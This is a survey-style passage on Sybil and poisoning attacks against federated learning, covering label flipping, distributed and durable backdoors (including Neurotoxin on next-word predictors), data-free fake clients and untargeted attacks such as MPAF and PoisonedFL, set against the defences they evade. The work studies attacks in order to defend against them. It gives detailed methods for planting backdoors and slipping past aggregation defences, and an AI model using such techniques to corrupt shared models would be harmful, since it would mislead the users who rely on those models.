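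Real updates have millions of entries, each with its own mask. To avoid sending such long masks, two phones agree on a short secret seed and each use it to generate the same random numbers. If a phone drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so every phone hands out encrypted pieces of its secrets beforehand, and the remaining phones can help the server reconstruct the missing masks. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each phone also adds a private mask, in case its update arrives after the server has reconstructed its other masks. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol tolerates up to a third of the phones dropping out. With about a thousand phones and a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without the protocol.

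Most defences against Sybils need to see individual updates. Krum measures the distances between them, and FoolsGold, by Fung and colleagues, looks for clients whose updates are too similar. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) note in *RoFL* that general-purpose cryptography could run such rules on hidden updates, but the overhead would be prohibitive. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that when updates are encrypted, an attacker can submit any erroneous parameters, and the server often has no test data with which to notice the damage.

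The server can still count the accounts in a round, but it cannot tell how many people own them. Bonawitz and colleagues write that phones have no built-in way to authenticate one another, so they exchange keys through the server. The protocol therefore gives ten Sybils ten sets of masks, as it would ten unrelated clients.

Sybils also threaten the privacy that secure aggregation provides. If an adversary controls A and B in the example and learns the total of 25, it can subtract its own 5 and 12 to recover C's update, 8. The full protocol is guaranteed to protect the remaining users only if the adversary controls at most about a third of the devices, a limit that a federation with open sign-up cannot enforce.

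### Noise as cover

Differential privacy protects users in a different way, by adding random noise. Its purpose is to make the result of a computation nearly as likely whether or not any one user took part. A parameter $\varepsilon$, called the privacy budget, sets how nearly. For every possible result $R$,

$$P(R \text{ with the user}) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(R \text{ without the user})$$

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, taking part can make a result at most 1.35 times as likely. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the factor is nearly 3,000, which is a weak promise. A smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise. In the variant that matters most for Sybils, each client adds the noise to its own update before sending it.

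The noise that clients add to their updates makes honest updates more scattered, so the server has to tolerate larger differences between them. Two clones that add independent noise no longer send the same update. The server also has to rely on each client to add the right amount, since it never receives the update without noise.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, built an attack that exploits the server's trust in clients to add their own privacy noise. They simulated 100 clients over 50 rounds, with one adversary controlling 20 of them. The paper calls these 20 Sybils, but they replaced existing clients instead of joining as extra ones, so they resemble compromised clients. Honest clients used a privacy budget of 8 and malicious ones used 0.3. A smaller budget means more noise, so the malicious clients added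 about 27 times as much, other things being equal.

The adversary adapted the noise to each aggregation rule:

- Against FedAvg, the malicious clients sent very noisy updates or gave all their noise the same sign, so that it added up instead of cancelling out.
- Against Krum, which favours updates that lie close together, the malicious clients all sent the same update, which put them at distance zero from one another, and chose the noise so that they were no further from honest clients than honest clients were from each other.
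- Against the trimmed mean, the malicious clients added negative noise to every parameter that would normally increase and positive noise to every parameter that would decrease. The values left after trimming then leaned the wrong way.

The table gives the resulting share of handwritten digits the model misread. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ran an older attack that adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

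| Aggregation rule | No attack | Gaussian noise | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 3% | 24% | 90% |
| Krum | 3% | 3% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 3% | 5% | 85% |

Random guessing among ten digits would give an error of 90%. On colour photographs, the attack had a smaller effect under the two defences, raising the error from 59% to 63% with Krum and to 65% with the trimmed mean. But the error was already high before the attack, so it had less room to rise. Jiang and colleagues did not run the adapted attack without differential privacy, so we can't tell from their results how much of the damage depended on the noise.

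One defence checks how updates affect the model's average loss, a measure of its prediction error, instead of inspecting the updates themselves. When the loss falls more slowly than expected, the server splits the updates into two halves, averages each half into a trial model, and asks randomly chosen clients to report the loss of both models on their own data. It keeps splitting the half with the higher loss until about a tenth of the clients or only three remain, and leaves those out of the round. This defence brought the error on digits back to 3%.

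The defence may not work as well elsewhere. If all 100 clients take part, one search removes at most about ten of them, so at least half of the 20 malicious clients stay in that round's average. The paper doesn't explain why the error nevertheless returns to its original level. More seriously, the clients report the losses. A malicious client that the server picks as a judge can report an enormous loss for whichever half contains fewer of its accomplices, and because the server averages the reports, one false report can decide the result. An honest client with rare data may also be removed, since its update may raise the loss on other clients' data.

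### Proofs about hidden updates

Cryptography can restore some of the checks that secure aggregation takes away. A zero-knowledge proof lets a client prove to the server that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing the number. RoFL, a system by Lycklama and colleagues, uses such proofs to enforce a limit on the size of every update. Along with the masked update, each client sends a commitment, which fixes the hidden values so that the client can't change them later, and a proof that those values respect the limit. The server can add up the commitments without seeing the hidden values, which lets it check that the masks cancel as they should.

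Limiting the length of each update stops one client from gaining the influence of many. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests, a single malicious client could plant a false answer in the model in one round by multiplying its update by 30 for digits or by 100 for photographs. A length limit prevented this, even against three attacks adapted to it. The limit was much less effective when the attack targeted rare inputs and the malicious client took part repeatedly.

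The tests assume that the adversary controls less than 5% of the clients in a round, but no proof in the system enforces this. Suppose 30 clients take part in a round and each update can have a length of at most 1. One malicious client can move the average by at most 1/30, but fifteen Sybils pushing in the same direction can move it by 1/2, even though all of their proofs are valid.

Deshmukh (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, argues that RoFL doesn't protect against fake clients and that Sybils could even loosen its limit on update length. The server can set the limit as a multiple of the median update length, and clients report those lengths openly. An adversary with more than half of the accounts could send long updates until the median rises. Deshmukh did not test this and concedes that so many Sybils would damage the model long before the limit moved.

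In an experiment in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), Sybils trained on real health records with the labels inverted, using the same procedure as honest clients. Their updates had ordinary sizes, so scaling down large updates didn't separate them from honest ones. With five Sybils, the model's AUC (a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) fell by about 0.13, the same as with no defence. The server could see the updates and applied the size limit directly, so a proof that a hidden update respects the same limit would give it no more information.

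*EIFFeL* (2021) goes further and lets the server enforce any integrity check on hidden updates and remove those that fail from the total. With 100 clients, 10% of which sent poisoned updates, it trained a digit classifier as accurately as a federation without poisoning, at 2.4 seconds per round. But any check needs a criterion that fake clients fail and honest ones pass, and no such criterion exists for a Sybil that has trained properly on plausible invented data.

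These systems therefore check numbers and leave open how many people sent them.

### Sealed hardware

Another way to protect updates is to combine them inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware can also prove to outsiders which program is running there. Clients could send encrypted updates to that program, which could decrypt and compare them, drop suspicious ones and release only the combined result. The server's operator would get the benefit of comparing updates without anyone being able to read them.

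The sealed program cannot tell the two worlds apart either, because it receives the same updates as an ordinary server. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) proposes a design of this kind, and the same problem affects its protection of clients against a dishonest server. Some of the clients act as auditors, and security depends on most of the honest auditors agreeing. A dishonest server could fill the audit group with clients it controls, and the paper states that corrupted clients "cannot be differentiated from honest ones".

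The paper's solution is to choose the auditors at random and require more than half of them to agree. For example, if 67 of 100 auditors must agree and no more than 33 are corrupt, any 67 who agree will include most of the honest auditors. If 20% of all clients are corrupt, a random group of 100 will include more than 33 corrupt auditors less than once in a thousand draws. If 40% are corrupt, this happens about nine times in ten. The server's operators need to know the share of corrupt clients to set the threshold, but they don't know it in an open federation where accounts are easy to create. Sealed hardware guarantees that the right program ran, but it doesn't show how many people sent the updates.

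### What seeing the data would change

According to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Sybils may be harder to detect because the server cannot view client data. Li and colleagues list "private, uninspectable datasets" among the features that open federated learning to attack. The server can still detect some Sybils without seeing the data, and seeing it would not expose all the others.

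Without secure aggregation, the server can't see clients' data but can compare their updates, which lets it detect Sybils that send identical updates. In the experiment on health records, identical Sybils had a similarity of exactly 1, and a defence that compares clients reduced their weight to zero. The defence no longer suppressed the Sybils when each added its own random noise to its copy of the update. Secure aggregation prevents this comparison by hiding individual updates from the server, though the server may still have information about the accounts, such as when they signed up.

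If the server could access the clients' data, it would catch many more fake clients. It would detect images of 1s labelled as 7s, datasets that several accounts share, and accounts that claim 3,000 examples but have none. It could also compute each update itself, so no client could multiply its update by ten or send invented numbers. That would be ordinary centralised training, in which attackers could influence the model only through the data they supply.

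Reading the data would expose a wrong label only if there were an independent standard for the right one. A picture of a 1 has such a standard, since it shows a 1 no matter who sends it. In a keyboard federation, however, the label is the word a user typed next, and two honest people may complete the same sentence differently. If an adversary's accounts repeatedly finish a sentence with a certain brand name, no single message has a wrong label.

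An adversary could also supply ten different datasets that are all correct and plausible. The hybrid adversary in *Fake or Compromised?* comes close to doing this with generated images. Such datasets can still distort the model by making one person's preferences count ten times.

The example of the ten clients applies even when the server can see all the data. Suppose 19 accounts take part. Nine have data that favour the value 0, and ten have data that favour 1. If the ten accounts belong to ten people, the right average is 10/19, or 0.53. If they all belong to one person, that person should count once among ten people, and the right average is 0.1. Any answer is off by at least 0.21 in one of the two cases. The server cannot tell which case it is in, because the data are the same in both.

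## Targeted attacks: changing the model's answer on chosen inputs

An adversary with a few Sybils can make a shared model give wrong answers on one kind of input while leaving its other answers almost unchanged. The number of Sybils needed depends on how much honest data covers the chosen input, and in a small experiment two were enough. Once the Sybils stop taking part, training by the honest participants gradually reverses the effect.

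### Teaching a model that a 1 is a 7

The simplest targeted attack is label flipping. The adversary takes ordinary examples of one class, labels them as another, and trains on them as an honest client would. Fung and colleagues demonstrated it in 2018 on handwritten digits. Ten honest clients each held all the training images of a single digit. Each Sybil held images of 1s labelled as 7s.

The model had a single layer with 7,840 weights, one for each combination of 784 pixels and ten digits. To score an image as a possible 1, it multiplies each pixel's brightness by that pixel's weight for "1" and adds up the results. It does the same for the other nine digits, turns the ten scores into probabilities, and picks the most probable digit. Training ran for 3,000 rounds. In each round, every client drew 50 of its images at random and computed one update from them, and the server averaged the updates.

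| | No Sybils | One Sybil | Two Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1s read correctly | 96.5% | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| 1s read as 7s (attack rate) | 0.0% | 35.9% | 96.2% |
| Other digits read correctly | 90.2% | 89.4% | 88.8% |

A short calculation explains why the second Sybil made so much difference. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer "1" for an image of a 1. An honest client's update pushes the score for "1" up in proportion to $1-p$, and a Sybil's update pushes it down in proportion to $p$. If $h$ honest clients and $s$ Sybils train on images of 1s, the pushes cancel when

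$$h(1-p) = s\,p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{h}{h+s}$$

With one honest client and one Sybil, $p$ is one half. The model then gives 1 and 7 about equal probability, so small differences between images determine its answer, which fits the split of 60.7% to 35.9%. With two Sybils, $p$ falls to one third and the probability of "7" rises to two thirds. Because the model always gives its most probable answer, it labels nearly every 1 as a 7.

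The formula leaves out the nine honest clients that have no 1s. Two Sybils were enough to overcome ten honest clients because only one of those clients could contradict the Sybils. In a 2020 talk, Fung and colleagues raised the question of whether an attacker would need at least ten.

The same reasoning applies when many clients hold some data of the attacked class. Suppose each of the ten honest clients had an even mixture of digits, so that a tenth of its images were 1s. Together they would push as hard on 1s as one client with nothing else, and two Sybils training only on mislabelled 1s would still outweigh them. If the attacked class makes up a fraction $q$ of the honest data and there are $n$ honest clients, the adversary needs

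$$m > q\,n \quad \text{Sybils, a Sybil share of more than} \quad \frac{q}{1+q}$$

By this estimate, an attacker facing 1,000 honest clients would need more than 100 Sybils to target a class that makes up a tenth of the data, but only 21 for a class that makes up 2%. Fung and colleagues also used network-traffic data, in which the malicious patterns they attacked made up about 2% of the total. An attacker who wanted the model to label such traffic as normal would need far fewer accounts than the size of the federation suggests. The estimate assumes that all clients have equal weight and take one training step per round, so it is only a rough guide when clients train for longer before reporting.

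The experiment used a minimal federation with a one-layer model. Every client took part in every round, and no two honest clients held the same class. The attack was also easy to notice. The model misclassified every 1, and about a ninth of the test images are 1s, so accuracy over all ten digits fell by about 12 points. Testing the model on 1s alone would also have revealed the failure.

### Extra identities for industrial devices

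Sybils also increase the adversary's chance of being selected for a training round. In *SCA*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues used this in a label-flipping attack. They considered industrial devices, such as sensors that often go offline. Their federation had 50 devices, and the server picked five clients at random in each round.

The adversary controls some of the real devices and gives each one several Sybils. All of these identities train on flipped labels. They average their poisoned models, and each identity sends that average to the server when the server selects it. The averaging is meant to remove variation that might make one of the poisoned models look abnormal.

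The table compares the share of malicious updates that Xiao and colleagues measured with the share expected if the server picks evenly among all identities, real and fake.

| Malicious devices, out of 50 | Measured, no Sybils | Measured, five Sybils per device | Expected, five Sybils per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 22% | 20% |
| 5 | 11% | 27% | 40% |
| 10 | 21% | 41% | 60% |
| 15 | 30% | 58% | 72% |
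| 20 | 39% | 66% | 80% |

Sybils clearly gave the adversary more places, but the measured shares do not match random selection. Most are lower than expected, though with nine Sybils on each of five devices the share was 65%, above the expected 53%. The paper does not explain these differences, so its figures are better evidence that Sybils increase the adversary's share than of how much they increase it.

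The damage grew with the number of identities. When the adversary tried to make a model classify aeroplanes as birds, five malicious devices with seven Sybils each lowered overall accuracy about as much as 20 malicious devices without Sybils. With five Sybils on each of five devices, the model made this mistake more than twice as often as an unattacked model, though that can still be a low rate when the mistake is rare. Accuracy on the other classes stayed close to normal.

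Xiao and colleagues used pictures of clothes and small colour photographs in place of industrial data and simulated all the devices on one computer. They tested how well the attack was hidden by counting abnormal updates, and found fewer than in an attack without Sybils. But every malicious identity sends the same average, so a server that compares clients with one another could easily detect them.

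### Backdoors and divided triggers

Unlike label flipping, a backdoor does not show up on ordinary test data. The adversary adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some training images and labels them with the answer it wants. The model learns to give that answer whenever the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. In a next-word predictor, the trigger can be a phrase. The attack rate for a backdoor is measured only on test inputs that carry the trigger.

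A server's own test images would not contain the mark, so the model would pass the test. Honest clients hold no marked images either, so their data do not directly contradict the false association. By the count above, $q$ is close to zero.

In 2020, Xie and colleagues designed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) for several malicious clients. They divided the trigger into four small bars near a corner of the image and gave one bar to each of four clients. Each client trained only on images with its own bar, so no single update contained the whole trigger, but the finished model responded when all four bars appeared together. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) notes that the clients also scaled up their updates. Xie and colleagues reported that the attack was stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than an attack in which one client trained on the whole trigger.

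The comparison set four attackers against one, so it changed the number of attackers as well as dividing the trigger. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a divided trigger with a whole trigger carried by the same number of attackers. They ran that comparison in 875 simulated trainings, each with 100 clients holding non-IID images and ten clients picked per round. Most of the trainings used one of three set-ups: one attacker with the whole trigger, four attackers with the whole trigger, or four attackers with one piece each.

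Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every case, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. When both versions were tuned equally, dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points. Lian and colleagues also repeated the original experiment, in which four attackers send scaled-up updates one after another. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the success rate was 8.5 points higher for four attackers with divided triggers than for a single attacker who had sent one update, and 22.8 points higher for four attackers with the whole trigger. A single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four with the whole trigger.

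The advantage came mostly from having more poisoned updates, which extra accounts supply. An adversary with Sybils does not need to divide the trigger cleverly.

Dividing the trigger did not help the attackers get past the server's defences either, as four defences that filter or limit updates worked about equally well against divided and whole triggers. The model also did not learn the four bars as a single trigger. When shown only the most effective bar, it gave the attacker's answer at a median of 86% of the rate for the full trigger, compared with 19% when the attackers had trained on the whole trigger. The position of the pieces mattered more. With a bar in each corner of the image, the divided trigger worked better than the whole one on three sets of images. Its success rate also stayed 23 points higher after the server used a repair method that searches for a trigger and trains the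 model to ignore it. These results cover small patches on images and plain averaging, and are weak evidence about text.

### Fake clients with no data

The label-flipping and divided-trigger attacks need examples of the task, which a Sybil may not have. *DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a Sybil without them can plant a backdoor. It first tests two earlier attacks by clients with real data against a server that scales down long updates. Their success rates were 97.9% and 98.7% when 20% of clients were malicious, but both were about 0.5% when 1% were. The paper therefore proposes reaching the higher share with fake clients, which an adversary can run on phone emulators.

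The fakes train on unrelated images. For a model that classifies ordinary photographs they used traffic signs, and for a model that classifies traffic signs they used photographs. A fake client starts from the current global model and adjusts it to reduce

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{trigger}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{length}} + L_{\text{direction}} + L_{\text{variety}})$$

$L_{\text{clean}}$ grows when the new model's answers on unmarked images differ from the global model's, so the attacker can preserve the model's abilities without knowing the right answers. $L_{\text{trigger}}$ grows when the new model fails to give the attacker's answer on marked images. The other three terms disguise the update, and $\lambda$ (0.5 in the tests) sets their weight. $L_{\text{length}}$ keeps the update short. The remaining two use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two updates point the same way and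 0 when they are at right angles. $L_{\text{direction}}$ controls the update's similarity to the change the attacker expects in the global model, and $L_{\text{variety}}$ controls the similarity among the fakes. Both push the similarity toward zero, since honest updates are nearly at right angles to one another after the first rounds.

The tests had 100 clients, 20 of them fake, and picked 20 clients per round. On three image datasets and against five aggregation methods, including plain averaging, the attack rate reached nearly 100% within about 20 rounds. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than one percentage point on two datasets and by one to three points on the traffic signs. With only five fakes, the attack rate still exceeded 94% against FLAME, a defence that discards updates pointing away from the rest, shortens long ones and adds noise. When the training data was images of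 random noise, the attack rate was still close to 90%.

The attack needs a global model that is nearly finished training, because a fake client that copies the model's answers can only preserve skills the model already has. The experiments started from trained models to save time, so they do not show whether the attack works early in training. They also did not test a share of fake clients below 5%. The attack solves the problem of missing data, but the adversary must still get enough fake accounts past the server.

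### Backdoors behind secure aggregation

DarkFed's disguises matter only if the server can inspect updates, which secure aggregation prevents. One defense, RoFL, tries to limit the damage by checking the length of each hidden update. Besides the attempt to loosen RoFL's length limit, Deshmukh proposed a Sybil-tail attack, which targets rare inputs, the "tail" of the data.

The length limit is weak against a client that repeatedly attacks rare inputs, because there is too little honest data about them to undo each small poisoned change. The attacker only needs to be present in most rounds, and Deshmukh points out that Sybils make this possible. In a federation with 1,000 honest clients and 100 picked per round, about 30 Sybils would give the attacker at least one place in 95% of rounds. They would fill three of the 100 places on average, which is below the 5% that RoFL's tests allowed for.

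Deshmukh did not implement the attack, which assumes that the adversary can open accounts freely and knows which inputs are rare. RoFL's experiments support the attack's main step. Deshmukh's suggestion that the Sybils' data would also create new "artificial tail targets" is less convincing, because inputs that only the Sybils hold are of no use to the adversary unless real users also type or photograph them.

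### After the Sybils leave

A poisoned model does not stay poisoned on its own, because honest clients keep updating it. In the digit experiment, if the two Sybils left, $s$ would become zero and the formula would give $p = 1$. Updates from the client with real 1s would gradually retrain the model to recognize them. The survey by Li, Guo and colleagues lists continuous participation among the conditions for successful label flipping.

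A backdoor can last longer, since honest clients have no marked inputs to correct it with. It still fades because honest updates change the same parameters. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) explains this with an attacker who needs to change just one parameter. Honest clients may move that parameter back in any later round, so the chance that it has stayed changed shrinks as training continues.

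Their remedy uses the fact that most of the change in a typical round falls on a small fraction of the parameters. The attacker finds the roughly 1% of parameters that moved most in the previous round's combined change and trains the backdoor only in the others. This adds one line of code to an existing attack.

Zhang and colleagues measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the last poisoned update until its attack rate fell below 50%. The table gives results for next-word predictors trained on Reddit posts. The trigger was a phrase about people of a certain nationality or skin colour, and the model completed it with an insult.

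| Test | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| Three-word trigger, 80 attack rounds | 78 | 123 |
| One-word trigger, 80 attack rounds | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round, 150 attack rounds | 56 | 154 |
| Server adds a little noise, 40 attack rounds | 13 | 41 |

A single common word was the hardest trigger to keep working, because honest users often type it. Phrases about roads in particular cities, which few users type, kept working longer even without Neurotoxin.

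These lifespans are short compared with a full training run. Training on phones completes roughly 500 to 1,000 rounds a day, so 67 rounds take two to three hours and 154 rounds take four to seven. An adversary who wants the backdoor in the released model therefore has to attack near the end of training or attack again after it fades.

Zhang and colleagues describe their attacker as weak because only 0.2% to 1% of all updates were poisoned in the main tests. But the tests guaranteed the attacker one of the ten places in every round of the attack, which usually lasted at least 40 rounds. Under random selection, an adversary would need a tenth of the available clients to get one place per round on average, or about 890 Sybils alongside 8,000 honest clients. An adversary with 0.01% of clients would be selected about once in a thousand rounds, and the effect of each poisoned update would fade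 long before the next one. The experiment is a better model of many Sybils that join for an hour or two and then leave than of a few hijacked phones.

Newer attacks last longer. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) proposed FCBA, which gives each malicious client a different combination of the trigger's pieces. A trigger split into four pieces has 14 combinations that are neither empty nor complete, so the attack needs 14 malicious clients. After 120 rounds with only honest clients, its success rate was 99.5% on handwritten digits, 79.5% on colour photographs and 57.8% on traffic signs.

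The number of attackers again explains most of this. When Lian and colleagues replaced one attacker with 14, all using the whole trigger, the attack rate on colour photographs was 48.7 points higher at the end of the attack. The gap grew to 58.2 points after 100 honest rounds, so the extra attackers also made the backdoor more durable. Giving the 14 attackers different combinations had added another 9.1 points by then.

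Lian and colleagues also found that 12 of the 19 studies they reviewed reported no results from rounds with only honest clients. In one of the others, an attack called SATA kept an attack rate of 86.7% after 100 such rounds, but that was the best of three runs. An attack rate measured while the attackers are still sending updates, as in the DarkFed tests, does not show whether the backdoor would last after they stop.

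A server can try to remove a backdoor by continuing to train after the suspicious period. Zhang and colleagues mention retraining on trusted devices, which ensures that no attacker takes part in the extra rounds. An open federation without such devices cannot guarantee this. An adversary who hijacks phones may lose them when their owners update or replace them, but one who runs Sybils on its own machines can keep them connected until training ends.

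## Untargeted attacks: spoiling or delaying the whole model

The two Sybils that trained a model to classify 1s as 7s had to outweigh only the one honest client that held images of 1s. An adversary who wants the model to fail on every kind of input has to outweigh all the honest clients. This adversary has no real data, sees only the global model, and does not know the server's aggregation rule.

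Earlier untargeted attacks relied on information that fake clients lack. In LIE (short for "a little is enough"), for example, the adversary starts with the updates of genuine clients, averages them, and shifts the average far enough to do damage but not far enough to look unusual.

### Random noise and reversed steps

Cao and Gong tried two simple substitutes before they designed their own attack, MPAF. In the random attack, the fake clients send random numbers multiplied by a large factor. In the history attack, they compare the current global model $w_t$ with the previous one, $w_{t-1}$, and send the difference with its sign reversed:

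$$g = -\lambda\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

The factor $\lambda$ makes the update large. Honest training tends to move the model in similar directions from one round to the next, so an update that reverses the last step should oppose the next one.

Either attack reduced a model trained with FedAvg to random guessing with only ten fake clients among 1,000 real ones. Defences weakened both attacks. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records used to predict which of 100 types a customer belongs to, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by at most 4%.

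Cao and Gong suspect that the small pushes that get past a defence differ in direction from round to round and cancel out. With random pushes, the model's distance from its starting point grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 200 steps of equal length it is typically about 14 steps away. Reversal cancels itself out more directly, because if the fake clients move the model backwards in one round, they reverse that step in the next and push the model forwards again.

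Defences that discard whole updates easily catch those made of random numbers. *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested this with malicious clients that submitted random parameters. Multi-Krum let through 2.6% of these updates when the model was learning to classify pictures of clothes and 6.6% when it was learning to classify colour photographs. Bulyan, which applies Multi-Krum and then a trimmed mean, let through 3.3% with the clothes and none with the photographs.

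### A fixed destination

MPAF gives the fake clients a fixed place to drag the model. The adversary picks a base model $w'$, which has the same structure as the global model but is useless at the task. A model with random parameters will do. In every round, each fake client sends

$$g = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

Suppose a parameter is 0.8 in the global model and 0.2 in the base model. The fake clients push it down in proportion to the difference of 0.6. If honest clients raise it to 0.9, the fake clients push harder. The adversary needs no information beyond the global model, which the server supplies.

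Cao and Gong tested MPAF on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and Purchase. The federation had 1,000 real clients and, by default, 100 fake ones, so Sybils made up 9.1% of all clients. Training lasted 200 rounds for the image datasets and 500 for Purchase, and every client took part in every round. The results are averages over 20 runs.

Ten fake clients, a share of 1%, again reduced FedAvg to random guessing because the default settings greatly amplified their updates. Cao and Gong set $\lambda$ to one million, and on the image tasks the server multiplied each combined update by 0.01. Ten fake clients out of 1,010 therefore moved the model by about 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 10/1,010, or 99 times its distance to the base model. The model far overshot the base model, and the next round sent it even further in the other direction.

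The defences held up better, but MPAF still did far more damage than noise or reversal. On Purchase, accuracy under the trimmed mean fell by 32% with 100 fake clients and by 49% with 250, which made up 20% of all clients. This happened even though the server knew the exact number of fake clients and trimmed that many values from each end.

Trimming does not undo the attack, because it also removes honest values. Suppose five honest clients report −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for a parameter, which average 0, and one fake client reports 1,000. Trimming one value from each end removes the 1,000 and the −2, and the remaining values average 0.5. A fake report of 10 would have the same effect. This fits the experiments, where raising $\lambda$ above about 1 did little extra damage under the trimmed mean.

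The number of clients in each round did not matter much either. Accuracy under the trimmed mean fell significantly whether the server picked 1% of the clients or all of them. The protection that Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute to sampling depends on the adversary missing most rounds. But an adversary with 9.1% of the clients has at least one in about 65% of rounds, even when the server picks only 11.

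Since MPAF depends on long updates, the natural countermeasure is norm clipping, which scales down every update longer than a set limit. Cao and Gong combined it with the trimmed mean and tested it on the pictures of clothes. The model classified 85% of the images correctly without an attack or a limit, but under attack it reached at most 68% with any limit they tried. A tighter limit restrained the fake clients more but also shortened honest updates, so the model learned less even without an attack.

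Cao and Gong suggest that an adversary could replace the useless base model with a backdoored one, which would turn MPAF into a targeted attack. They did not test this.

### One direction throughout training

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, a preprint that later appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that MPAF also cancels part of its own effect. Gong was also an author of the MPAF paper.

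MPAF was tested on a digit classifier with 20 fake clients per 100 real ones and the trimmed mean as the aggregation rule. In every round, a fake client's update pushed more than 35% of the parameters in the opposite direction from the round before. This can happen because when a parameter overshoots its value in the base model, the fake clients push it back in the next round.

A second attack, built around the updates of honest clients, showed the same link between consistency and damage. For nearly the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10% of its parameters changed direction, and the model made many errors. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% did, and the model recovered.

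Xie and colleagues therefore designed PoisonedFL, in which every fake client pushes the model in the same direction in every round. The adversary sets this direction at the beginning by choosing at random whether to push each parameter up or down. A defence may shrink the effect in any single round, but what remains adds up over the rounds. A model that has moved far enough in a random direction makes predictions no better than chance.

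The fake clients also adjust the length of their updates, because the server may discard a very long update and a very short one has little effect. The adversary cannot see what the server does with the updates, so it infers this from changes in the global model. If the server is using the updates, clearly more than half of the parameters will have moved in the chosen directions over recent rounds. If the server is discarding them, about half will match by chance, and the adversary then reduces the length. The fake clients also imitate the relative sizes of honest changes across the parameters, which they estimate from the movement of the global model.

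The experiments had 1,200 real clients and 240 fake ones, so 16.7% of the clients were fake. The server picked a tenth of the clients in each round. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the final model got wrong. Random guessing would get 90% wrong on the digits and 99% wrong on Purchase.

| Aggregation rule | Digits: no attack | Digits: MPAF | Digits: PoisonedFL | Purchase: no attack | Purchase: MPAF | Purchase: PoisonedFL |
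|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 2.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 8.7 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 2.8 | 75.3 | 11.1 | 12.1 | 73.6 |
| Median | 4.7 | 8.7 | 86.5 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 70.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 11.3 | 88.7 | 8.4 | 35.1 | 53.9 |
| Norm clipping | 2.3 | 31.0 | 90.3 | 8.3 | 26.0 | 70.7 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 | 3.4 | 88.7 | 21.5 | 23.5 | 67.3 |
| FLAME | 2.9 | 2.7 | 88.6 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 28.1 |
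| FLCert | 3.3 | 6.5 | 88.1 | 18.3 | 34.9 | 43.6 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 4.7 | 90.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 99.4 |

FLTrust compares each client's update with one that the server computes on a small clean dataset. FLCert trains several models on separate groups of clients and combines their predictions by voting. Its mathematically guaranteed accuracy drops to zero once a moderate number of clients are malicious. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, so it misses fake clients designed to send consistent updates.

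MPAF had little effect against Multi-Krum, FLTrust, FLAME and FLDetector, which Cao and Gong had not tested. PoisonedFL damaged the model under all eight defences. Across five datasets, it raised the error by between 16 and 91 percentage points, with the smallest increase under FLAME on Purchase. In 29 of 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation rule, the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, five fake clients per 100 real ones were enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

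Xie and colleagues then tried three countermeasures designed for PoisonedFL:

- The server counts how often the signs in each client's update change between rounds. Fake clients stood out because their signs never changed, until each of them reversed a small random portion of its signs in every round.
- The server looks for clients whose updates lie unusually close together. The authors told the server how many fake clients there were, but the fakes escaped detection by adding random noise to their updates.
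- The server shrinks the total change to the model since the start of training to a preset length. This reduced the error, but it remained high because the model had still moved in the wrong direction.

The sign test also requires the server to follow the same client across rounds, which it often cannot do in a federation of phones. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is harder to carry out in a closed federation.

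### Attackers that do not coordinate

A later study, *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), found PoisonedFL much weaker. It compared PoisonedFL and MPAF with its own attack, with 20% of the clients malicious in each test. For PoisonedFL and MPAF, these were injected fake clients. The table shows how many percentage points each attack took off the model's accuracy on handwritten digits.

| Aggregation rule | PoisonedFL, as tested by Xie and colleagues | PoisonedFL, as tested by Mouri and colleagues | XFED, as tested by Mouri and colleagues |
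|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 87.9 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| Median | 81.8 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 73.2 | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| FLTrust | 85.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FLAME | 85.7 | 3.6 | 79.2 |

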